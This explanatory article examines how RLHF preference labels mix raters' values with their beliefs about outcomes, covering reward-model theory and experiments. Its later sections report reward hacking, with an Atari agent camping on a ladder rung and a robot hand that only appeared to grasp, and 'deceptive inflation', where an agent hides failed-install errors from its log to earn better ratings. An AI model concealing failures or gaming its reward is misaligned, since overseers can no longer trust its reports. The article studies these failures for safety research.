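# Human feedback that encodes beliefs about outcomes rather than values

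## What a preference label is assumed to say

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Raters, also called annotators or labelers, choose the better of two answers to the same request. Each recorded choice is a preference label. The developer uses many thousands of labels to build a scoring program, the reward model, and then trains the AI model to produce answers that score highly.

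The method suits goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it at OpenAI to the language model GPT-3. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the retrained model, InstructGPT, to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

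Developers usually read preference labels as statements of what people value. But choosing the better answer often also requires a guess about whether the advice will work, what the person asking really wanted, or what the developer will do with the choice. The label records only the choice, so if the guess is wrong, the model learns the mistake as though it were a preference.

### From comparison to trained model

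Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides RLHF into four steps: raters compare outputs, and the developer then pools their judgments, fits a reward model to the pooled judgments, and trains the language model against that reward model.

The raters in the robot experiments compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Some developers collect finer judgments, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that they still reduce these judgments to a winner and a loser before fitting the reward model. He adds that the winner need not be a good answer, as long as the rater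 preferred it to the alternative shown.

When several raters judge the same pair of answers, pooling their labels may mean counting votes. Often, though, only one rater judges each pair. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money, even though their raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In that case the pooling happens inside the reward model, which gives each answer one score regardless of who judged it.

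In the last step, the developer trains the language model by trial and error to give answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) points out that these methods make the same assumptions about where preferences come from. Most of what follows therefore applies to them too.

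### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs a theory of how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as the most common basis for reward models. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the chance of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 95% if A scores three points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings is used to predict who will win. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Fitting the reward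 model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two numbers counts, and there are no effects of the individual annotator. Under the last assumption, two raters who look at the same pair must have the same probability of choosing A, so the model treats any disagreement between them as chance. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% probability that a rater had answered at random, because people slip even on easy pairs. This accounts for error, but not for two careful raters who choose differently because they expect different things to happen.

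### What the score stands for

The formula does not define the reward as a measure of human values. Christiano and colleagues introduced it as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments", and a judgment can have many causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the rater is using, and that the model does not assume human values are literally a single number. Ouyang and colleagues described their procedure as matching the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

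A developer who trains a model to maximize a score adopts the stronger reading of the label, treating the score as the thing worth having. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of measurement behind this practice: each person has a preference about a response, the rating task captures it, and pooling recovers the true signal where raters disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues object that people's preferences on hard questions may be unstable or absent. But even if every rater had firm and lasting preferences, the labels could still encode beliefs about outcomes rather than values.

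A stated preference and the values behind it can change independently. An RLHF algorithm cannot observe a person's reward function and has to approximate it from their choices, so *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) presents rating interfaces designed to change those choices without changing the reward function. If an interface can do that, something besides values must affect the label, and one obvious candidate is what the rater expects to happen.

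### A label as expected utility

Decision theory's standard way of combining what a person wants with what they expect is to calculate expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the act leads to each one. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, traces the idea to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its chance of happening.

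He also notes that RLHF leans on a later result in this tradition to justify fitting a single score. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. But in their theorem the utilities belong to outcomes. A rater judges an answer, and its outcome usually lies in the future. Applied to a label, the theory gives

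score of an answer = sum over outcomes of (believed probability of the outcome, given the answer) × (value of the outcome).

The reward model has to fit one number to a preference that depends on both the person's values and their beliefs about outcomes.

Suppose a user asks how to repair a dead wall socket. Answer A gives instructions that will either solve the problem or injure the user. Answer B tells the user to wait for an electrician, which only delays the repair. Two raters both value a solved problem at 10, a delay at 4, and harm to the user at −40. One, the confident rater, puts the risk of harm from A at 5%. The other, the wary rater, puts it at 20%.

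| | Believed risk of harm | Score of A | Score of B | Better answer | Bradley–Terry chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident rater | 5% | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 | 4 | A | 97% |
| Wary rater | 20% | 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 40 = 0 | 4 | B | 2% |
| Both, pooled half and half | | | | | 49% |

In general, A scores 10 − 50p, where p is the risk the rater believes A carries, so anyone with these values switches from A to B when p passes 12%. The confident rater's estimate is below 12% and the wary rater's is above it.

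If a developer pools their labels in equal numbers, and each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins about 49% of the time. A reward model that fits this rate will score the two answers almost equally, with B ahead by about 0.02 points. But the confident rater favours A by 3.5 points and the wary one favours B by 4. Both care which answer they get, and they want the same things, though a developer looking at the scores might conclude otherwise on either point. If an electrician showed them that the true risk was 2%, they would both score A at 9 and choose it.

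The score also depends on which raters are on shift, even when nobody's values change. With four wary raters for every confident one, A wins only 21% of comparisons, and the fitted gap grows to 1.3 points in favour of B.

Real raters do not do this arithmetic or fill in tables of probabilities. Lambert thinks essentially none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold in RLHF, because people's preferences drift and depend on framing. But the example requires only a much weaker assumption, that a rater who thinks harm is more likely is less inclined to choose the risky answer.

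There is good evidence that raters have to guess about outcomes. Early in the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required "too much speculation" about how people would eventually use the outputs. They replaced it with narrower checks, such as whether a text contained violent content or denigrated a protected class, which a rater can mostly settle by reading the text.

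The project still relied on guesswork in its final evaluations, which had separate instructions from the training labels. When two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters were to ask which was more likely to harm an end user. In borderline cases, they were to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Raters had to estimate a probability to answer the first question and state a preference to answer the second, and both answers went into the same ranking.

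### Three beliefs that can enter a label

In the socket example, the rater's belief about the risk of injury is a belief about the consequences of an answer. Raters can also bring in two other kinds of belief, which need separate treatment because different facts would correct them.

A belief about other people is a guess at what users, fellow raters or the developer would choose. Some tasks require such a guess. The InstructGPT raters had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this could differ from what the writer actually intended. Coyne distinguishes several roles that a developer may give raters, and cites questions such as whether most people would find an output offensive. A rater can truthfully answer yes to that question without being offended.

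A label can also depend on the rater's beliefs about how it will be used. Coyne gives the example of asking whether the system should be able to produce a given output at all. To answer, a rater has to consider the model that training will produce as well as the text on the screen.

All three can lead to the same label. In the dead socket example, three raters might choose B for different reasons. One thinks the instructions in A are dangerous. Another thinks they are fine but expects most colleagues to choose B, and her pay depends on agreeing with them. The third also thinks they are fine but fears that a model rewarded for A will later give repair instructions to people with gas leaks. The data would contain three identical votes for B, but better information about wiring would change only the first rater's mind.

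### Sincere, strategic and insincere choices

Political scientists have long studied choices that depend on more than preference. *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting* describes the textbook case, in which a voter whose favourite candidate has no chance of winning backs a second choice to keep out the worst one.

That case conflates the reason for a vote with its direction, but a voter can reason strategically and still vote for their favourite. Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, define an insincere vote by its direction alone, as a vote for anyone but the voter's favourite. A purely strategic voter, in their terms, casts such a vote only when it has a better expected result, and otherwise votes for the favourite. Kawai and Watanabe (2010), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, define strategic voters by their reasoning, as people who decide on the supposition that their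 vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result. In the published version of their study of Japanese general elections, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimated that between 63% and 85% of voters were strategic, while only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for someone other than the candidate they liked best.

A rater gives a sincere label when she chooses the option she prefers among those offered, without considering how others choose or how the developer will count her label. She gives a strategic label when she chooses an option for its expected effect on the final result or on her pay. A strategic label is insincere only if it goes against her preference. The rater who thinks A is the better answer but chooses B to match her colleagues for the money gives a label that is both strategic and insincere. If she had preferred B, her label would still be strategic, but it would match the sincere choice.

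Raters can have a strategic reason to choose the answer they like less, even when there are only two options. Their labels train a reward model that will score answers nobody has compared, so a rater can prefer A as an answer and still expect choosing B to produce a better trained model. In a two-candidate election, by contrast, a vote for the favourite is always the best vote, which is why Kawai and Watanabe leave such elections out of their model.

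A label that depends on beliefs can still be honest. The wary rater who picks B and the confident rater who picks A are both sincere. Even a strategic label can be honest if the developer has asked whether the system should be able to produce the output, because the task then includes thinking about the system's future behaviour. If a developer screened out every careless or lying rater, the wary and confident raters would both remain, and so would the near tie.

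## Expectations about what happens after the part being judged

The two raters in the dead socket example disagreed about what would happen after the user read the answer. Raters of robot videos face a simpler version of this problem, because a short clip may end before the behaviour turns out well or badly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scraped car is damaged on screen, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer its clip, because they would expect the other car to hit the wall.

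To turn labels into rewards, a developer needs a formula for how raters treat what happens after the part they judge. If the formula doesn't account for a rater's guess about what happens next, that guess becomes part of the reward.

### Four ways to score an unfinished clip

A clip is a sequence of states s (where the robot is) and actions a (what it does). The reward r(s, a) is how good action a is in state s, by the rater's values. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a given policy, V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a first and following the policy after that. The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than what the policy would have done. An asterisk marks quantities for the best possible policy. No action beats that policy, so A* is never above zero.

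All four models apply the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model to the difference between two clips' scores. They differ in how they score a clip that runs from state s₀ to state s_T.

| Model | Score of the clip | What the rater has to estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | Nothing beyond the clip |
| Cumulative advantage (regret with the sign reversed) | Σ A*(s_t, a_t) | How well the best policy would do |
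| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) | How much reward will follow the clip |
| Belief-based | Σ γ^t A^π(s_t, a_t), where π is the policy the rater imagines | How this agent would behave |

Partial return is the sum of the rewards in the clip a rater sees. Christiano and colleagues used it in their robot experiments, and most later work has done the same. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Under partial return, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both score −2, so the rater should be indifferent between them.

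Knox and colleagues proposed regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have certain results, it is

regret = V*(s₀) − (Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_T)).

The robot that walks towards the goal has a regret of 0. The one that walks away has a regret of 4, because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. When results are uncertain, the general formula in the table scores the decision rather than how it happened to turn out, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

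This difference affects what we can learn from the labels. Knox and colleagues consider a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A rater who picks the clip with more reward will rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. We therefore can't tell from her labels whether she would want the agent to gamble. A rater who judges by regret will prefer both gambling clips to the safe one if the prize is 11, and the safe one to both if it is 9. This second rater is comparing lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires, while the first compares only outcomes.

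*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that regret and partial return rank two clips the same way if the clips start in the same state, have deterministic transitions and run until the task is over. In that case, the person comparing them doesn't have to predict what happens after the clips end.

Regret models assume that raters can recognize the best behaviour when they see it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) drop that assumption in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Their bootstrapped return is the reward shown plus the rater's own, possibly wrong, estimate of the reward to come. The belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues still uses advantage but measures it against the policy the rater expects the trained agent to follow, which may be far from the best. Their formula gives later steps less weight through a discount factor γ between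 0 and 1.

### Evidence that raters look past the end

Knox and colleagues tested the partial return and regret models on people. They taught Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the van's destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, with small rewards and penalties for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 people.

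They measured each model's prediction error with a standard loss, on which blind guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. They also grouped pairs of clips by the difference in reward on screen. Within each group, participants still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, so their judgements took into account what could happen after the clip ended.

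The choice of model also affected the learned policies. When the researchers split the labels into small batches of roughly 18 to 90, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With batches of about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the labels specifically to help the partial return model. Without those labels, it did worse than a van moving at random.

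These participants had learned the game's rules and passed a test on them, so their expectations were probably close to correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people judge clips partly by what they expect to follow, but it cannot show which formula fits people whose expectations are wrong. Knox and colleagues also tried a version of bootstrapped return that used the true optimal values, and found that learning with regret did as well or better.

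### When a forecast becomes a reward

If raters consider the future but the developer fits a partial-return model, the raters' forecasts affect the learned reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how in a simple case, where raters compare single steps from the same state and choose by bootstrapped return. The starting reward is the same for both steps and cancels, so the label depends only on V, the rater's estimate of future return, at each end state. Partial return has no term for V, so the learner treats it as reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the rater's V plus a constant.

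This happens even when the rater's forecasts are perfectly accurate, because the agent earns reward for being close to success. Marklund and colleagues describe an example from Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018). In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward.

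Even a little of this can do harm, although rewarding progress can help an agent learn faster. Marklund and colleagues show this with a small environment in which the agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. To reach the goal, it has to leave that state, which takes a long time, and pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

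Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success. An agent that keeps trying averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward model assigns the intermediate state +5 instead of −1, because raters saw that it leads to the goal. Under this reward model, continuing to the goal earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The trained agent therefore stays in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

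Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed proportion of V into the reward, however small, causes this failure if the goal is valuable enough and the common state takes long enough to leave. Their proof covers only this three-state environment, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can revisit a promising state more easily than the goal.

Labels based on regret do less damage in theory. A learner that assumes the labels reflect partial return ends up treating A* as the reward, and an agent that maximizes A* exactly still behaves optimally. In practice the learner only approximates A*, and Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and others in which agents trained on the approximation did poorly.

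### A rater with the wrong map

A false forecast raises a further problem, which Marklund and Van Roy illustrate with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The rater wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly. She believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, but the edge is actually a wall.

For example, suppose the robot is in cell 2 of a row of seven cells and the treasure is in cell 7. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the treasure gives +10. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left, to cell 1, and clip B shows it taking two steps right, to cell 4.

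| | Reward shown | Expected afterwards, if the row wraps | Total | Expected afterwards, if it does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clip A (ends in cell 1) | −1 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Clip B (ends in cell 4) | −2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The mistaken rater prefers A because she thinks it leaves the robot one step from the treasure. A rater with the right map prefers B, although both have the same goal. Partial return cannot explain the disagreement, since it predicts that both raters will prefer A, which has the higher partial return.

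Suppose a developer interprets the mistaken rater's labels with the advantage model. The learning program uses the correct map, and the model treats the rater as if she had it too. Her labels imply that moving left is the best action at the left edge, where the correct map shows a wall. The program can explain the labels only if she values pushing against the wall, so it assigns this a reward large enough to make it better than walking to the treasure. An agent trained on that reward goes to the left edge and pushes against the wall.

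The bootstrapped model can represent the mistake separately from the reward by setting V to 9 in cell 1 and leaving the reward there unchanged. An agent can then discard V, plan with the correct map and the recovered reward, and walk right to the treasure.

The learner can tell an action's own appeal apart from what the rater expects to happen afterwards by using clips that end in the same cell. Suppose two clips end in cell 1, and the robot pushes against the wall once in the first and twice in the second. The rater expects the same things to happen from cell 1 onwards in both cases, so V cancels. She prefers the clip with one push because it wastes less time. From enough labels like that, the learner can infer that pushing against the wall has no appeal of its own.

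### Why the goal is recoverable

Marklund and Van Roy turn this argument into a general theorem. They assume that a person has preferences about whole futures, or more precisely about lotteries over endless sequences of states and actions, and also about clips, which are all that a developer can ask her to compare. Two axioms connect the two kinds of preference.

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function expresses her preferences about whole futures. She prefers one lottery to another when its expected total reward is higher, with later rewards discounted by a factor that approaches 1.
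- **Alignment.** She has some way of imagining how a clip continues, consisting of a policy and a set of beliefs about how the environment responds. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. In the imagined future, the share of time spent in each state in the long run must not depend on where the clip ended.

According to the Alignment Theorem, some pair (r, V) accounts for all her preferences between clips through the bootstrapped return, and in any such pair, r also expresses her preferences about whole futures. This holds even if her beliefs are completely wrong, because the axioms don't require the continuation she imagines to match the real one.

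The proof begins by splitting the value of an imagined future into the rewards in the clip and the rewards expected afterwards. An endless sum of rewards could be infinite, so Marklund and Van Roy measure each reward relative to the long-run average in the imagined future. The second axiom makes that average the same for every clip. The expected sum of these relative rewards after the clip then depends only on the clip's last state, so it can serve as V.

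They next show that all her choices together determine r except for its unit and zero point. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels and only the rewards matter. A learner can then place every action on a common scale by comparing long repetitions of that action with mixtures of the best and worst actions in different proportions.

Her beliefs affect the zero point because they determine the average that the proof subtracts. But adding the same constant to every step of every endless future doesn't change how those futures compare. It could change which policy is best in a task that can finish early. Knox and colleagues point out that if a learner turns a reward of −1 per step into +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. To apply the theorem to such a task, the developer would have to keep counting reward after the task ends.

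The proof also allows comparisons between any sequences of states and actions, including ones that could never occur in the real environment. Real datasets contain far fewer kinds of sequences.

### Simulations and limits

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated raters who judged a robot moving in a 5 × 5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, and expected it to make progress with 90% probability at each step. One believed the walls were solid, while the other believed the grid wrapped around and so put a high value on every corner. The raters compared random walks of length three and chose according to the bootstrapped formula, with the usual logistic noise.

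The learner recovered the same reward function from both sets of labels. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 for each of the 25 cells, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about eight times as many labels as Knox and colleagues collected from people. Marklund and Van Roy had made the task harder by removing all pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. Learning slowed considerably when they multiplied one rater's V by 2, 4 or 8. Making every clip end in the same cell sped it up, most of all where V was largest. A developer who can choose which clips to show could therefore reduce the influence of raters' forecasts, without knowing what they are, by choosing clips that end in the same place.

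The simulated raters followed the same formula that the learner was fitting, so the experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Real raters may not follow the formula. If they ignore the future, the bootstrapped learner still succeeds by setting V to zero. But if they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs about the environment, Marklund and Van Roy show that none of the three learners they compare reliably recovers the goal. This matters because regret did at least as well on Knox and colleagues' human data. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would cover the version of regret used when outcomes are certain.

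They also assume that the rater's beliefs stay fixed while she watches, but a real person who saw the robot bump into the wall might stop believing that the grid wraps around. They don't consider raters who misperceive what the robot did in the clip.

Language models present a more basic difficulty. Marklund and Van Roy stress that their method relies on clips that show outcomes as well as actions, so that raters can partly see whether their goals are being met. But a rater judging instructions for repairing a socket sees no outcome. Two different answers also usually leave the user in different positions, so the rater's forecasts of what happens next would cancel out in few comparisons.

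A developer could instead ask raters directly about their forecasts. *RENEW* (2026) proposes a method in which raters say which of two imagined paths is more realistic, and uses the labels to train a model of how the environment works. A rater asked which path is better may choose one where the robot teleports through a wall, because it arrives sooner, but will reject that path when asked which is more realistic. Questions like that would reveal the wrap-around rater's belief, whereas her ordinary preference labels look like those of someone who likes the left edge.

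### Beliefs about the agent being trained

A rater may know exactly how the environment works and still misjudge the agent's abilities. Dandekar and colleagues describe two clips of a car driving safely to the same destination, one by a short route along the edge of a cliff and the other by a long route well away from it. The short route is better if the trained car can copy it perfectly and drive well afterwards, but if the car is a little clumsy, rewarding that route may lead it to drive off the cliff.

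In the regret model, the rater judges each route by what a perfect driver could achieve, while in the belief-based model she judges it by what she thinks this car will do. Two raters can therefore agree about the cliff, the value of time and how bad a crash would be, but disagree about the clips because one trusts the car more.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief by its results. Fix a limited set of clip pairs, and consider every possible way of labelling them. Some labelling leads to the best trained policy that this set of pairs can produce, and an ideal belief is one that would make a rater give those labels. They then define the disagreement δ as the gap between the rater's estimate of Q for some action and the ideal estimate. If she is wrong about one action in one state, they prove that

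expected return with her labels ≥ expected return with ideal labels − δ / (1 − γ).

A wrong estimate changes the agent's behaviour only if the error is big enough to make a worse action look best, and that action can be worse by at most δ. In the worst case, the agent repeats the mistake at every step. The discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). This limit is about 3.3δ when γ is 0.7, but the loss can be as large as 100δ when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee is weak over long horizons.

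The theorem assumes that

- raters compare single steps and make no random errors;
- the agent stores a separate choice for each state and follows every label;
- the ideal belief describes the trained agent's prospects accurately, since the proof moves between the two.

If the rater is wrong in several states, the bound uses the largest δ. A tighter version weights each error by how often the agent visits the state, so a false belief about a rarely used road has little effect. Dandekar and colleagues also derive a looser bound for noisy labels. They have no bound for neural networks, in which a label about one state can change behaviour in others.

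### How much a mistaken belief cost in simulation

Dandekar and colleagues tested a limited agent in a simulated 7 × 7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200 each. The agent took a random action some fraction of the time, no matter how well it had learned. The simulated rater based its labels on an assumed value for that fraction, which could be wrong. The researchers trained the agent directly on comparisons of 100 random paths. The average returns are below, with results for correct beliefs in bold.

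| Rater's belief about random actions | Actual 0% | Actual 10% | Actual 30% | Actual 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | **7.92** | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | **1.47** | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, the agent that acted randomly 10% of the time earned 3.11 when the rater thought it was perfect and 1.47 when her belief was correct. That gap is much larger than the 95% confidence intervals, which are about ±0.15. A belief closer to the truth also didn't always give a better result than one further off. For the agent that acted randomly half the time, a rater who assumed 10% produced worse results than one who assumed 0%.

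Wrongly assuming a perfect agent led to a fairly small loss here, 0.37 when the true rate of random actions was 30% and 1.09 when it was 50%. The loss was much larger, 4.43, when the agent was perfect and the rater assumed 10% random actions. The table supports the claim that beliefs about the agent matter, but it also makes "assume the agent will do its best" look like better advice to raters than Dandekar and colleagues' discussion suggests.

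### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues also tested in an experiment whether such beliefs affect people's labels. They randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. One group watched a video of a self-driving car obeying the traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and overtaking a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. The control group saw no video. The researchers told all the participants that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car, so that the participants would think about a learning agent and not just grade the clips.

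Each participant then compared 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. All the driving was legal, and both videos in a pair covered the same route for the same length of time. In one video, the car saved time in a way that could end badly if it made a mistake, and in the other it drove cautiously. In one pair, for example, the car either overtook a slow vehicle on a single-lane road or stayed behind it. Participants recorded how strongly they preferred one video and how confident they were.

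The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, such as one where the correct answer was to prefer normal driving to running a red light. This left 146 participants, and the researchers randomly dropped a few to leave 46 in each group. They used only answers given with extremely high confidence and averaged these for each person.

The people who had seen the unsafe video chose caution more often than those who had seen the safe one (p = 0.015, after correcting for multiple comparisons). The researchers call the difference small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the chance that the unsafe-video viewer is the more cautious exceeds the reverse chance by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the unsafe video and 0.847 for the safe one).

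So showing people opposite videos can make their labels differ, but the study does not establish that either video changes the labels people would have given without it. The confidence filter adds some doubt. Participants reported their confidence after watching the video, which may have affected which answers they felt sure of. If so, the filter would have kept different kinds of answers in each group. Dandekar and colleagues defend the filter on the grounds that low confidence on online platforms often reflects rushed or inattentive answers.

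The video might also have changed what participants valued rather than what they believed about the car, since watching a crash could make people care more about safety, at least for the moment. To address this, the researchers had asked the participants who saw a video what skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety concerns. Answers from the unsafe group showed less confidence in the car. A change of belief is therefore the more likely explanation, though a person preoccupied with crashes might also list more safety skills.

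### Should raters allow for the agent's limits?

Dandekar and colleagues conclude that raters should consider what the agent is able to do after the part being judged. They count a label as good if it leads to a good trained agent, and a rater who assumes perfect driving may teach a clumsy agent to drive along the cliff. Raters should therefore usually assume the best behaviour that this particular agent can achieve. The exception is when labels are unlimited and free of noise, and the agent can learn and carry out any policy. In that case, raters should assume the best possible behaviour.

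This is difficult because a rater would need to predict how well the agent will perform after training, which depends partly on her own labels, other people's labels and an algorithm she has never seen. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal belief may require knowledge nobody has, and they use it only as a theoretical standard. In practice, they suggest that developers could tell raters about known limitations, such as a car's wide turning circle, or alternate between training and labelling and show raters the current agent before each round. The clips should be representative of what the agent does, because a developer could steer raters towards the labels it wanted by hiding the agent's failures.

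Correcting raters' beliefs makes their labels more useful for the current agent, but it also ties the labels to that agent. Suppose well-informed raters choose the long route for a clumsy car because they are worried about its steering. A year later, the developer reuses their labels for a much better car. The reward model still favours the long route, since nothing in the data indicates that the raters were worried about the old car's steering rather than fond of inland roads. Marklund and Van Roy's approach would avoid this if it worked on real labels, because it aims to separate raters' beliefs from a goal that stays the same when the forecast changes, which would make the labels useful for the next agent too.

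A developer might also try to train raters to follow a chosen preference model, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* proposes. If raters could learn to judge only the rewards on screen, their forecasts would no longer affect their choices and partial return would be the right formula, but they would have to prefer the car that is about to hit the wall.

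## Judging behaviour and results the rater cannot see

Even a rater who judges only what is on screen has to interpret it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched videos of the hand. Sometimes it was only in front of the ball, but on video this looked like a grasp, so the raters gave good feedback. They wanted the right outcome but were mistaken about what had happened.

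Raters of AI assistants have the same problem when a model searches the web or runs programs out of their sight. They also usually have to judge advice before anyone has acted on it. In both situations they have to guess at what they cannot see. The rater who thought the grid wrapped around believed this before the robot moved, and the robot could not change her belief. But a model can change a rater's guess through what it reports or how confidently it recommends something, and training may reward it for doing so.

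### Scoring a log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of what an AI did. Let s be the full history and o the part she observes. G(s) is the return of the history, meaning its total reward by her values, and B(s | o) is the probability she gives to that history after seeing o. Her score for the observation is

score(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all possible histories s.

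This is the expected utility formula from the socket example, applied to events that have already happened. The rater compares two observations using these scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer who assumes the rater saw everything will assign her score to the history, giving the function Lang and colleagues call G_obs. If a failed job and a job nobody attempted leave the same log, G_obs gives them the same value.

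In their main example, an agent is setting up a computer. It has installed the graphics drivers and can now stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. If it tries, it can log normally or use a command that discards error messages. The rater sees only the log. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and another 10 for a working CUDA. It loses 5 points for a failed attempt and 1 more for hiding the failure.

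If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent either stopped, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely scores the log at −2. She scores an openly reported failure at −4, so an agent that fails gets a higher score by hiding the error.

The table applies Lang and colleagues' formulas to two cases. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when she sees the ambiguous log. The best figure in each column is in bold.

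| Agent's choice | True average: 50% chance of success | Rater's average: 50% suspicion | True average: 10% chance of success | Rater's average: 90% suspicion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install, normal logging | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Install, errors hidden | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |

If installing CUDA is as likely to succeed as to fail, the agent should try it and report any errors. Ordinary RLHF instead trains the agent to hide errors whenever the rater's suspicion is below 83%. Lang and colleagues call this kind of concealment deceptive inflation.

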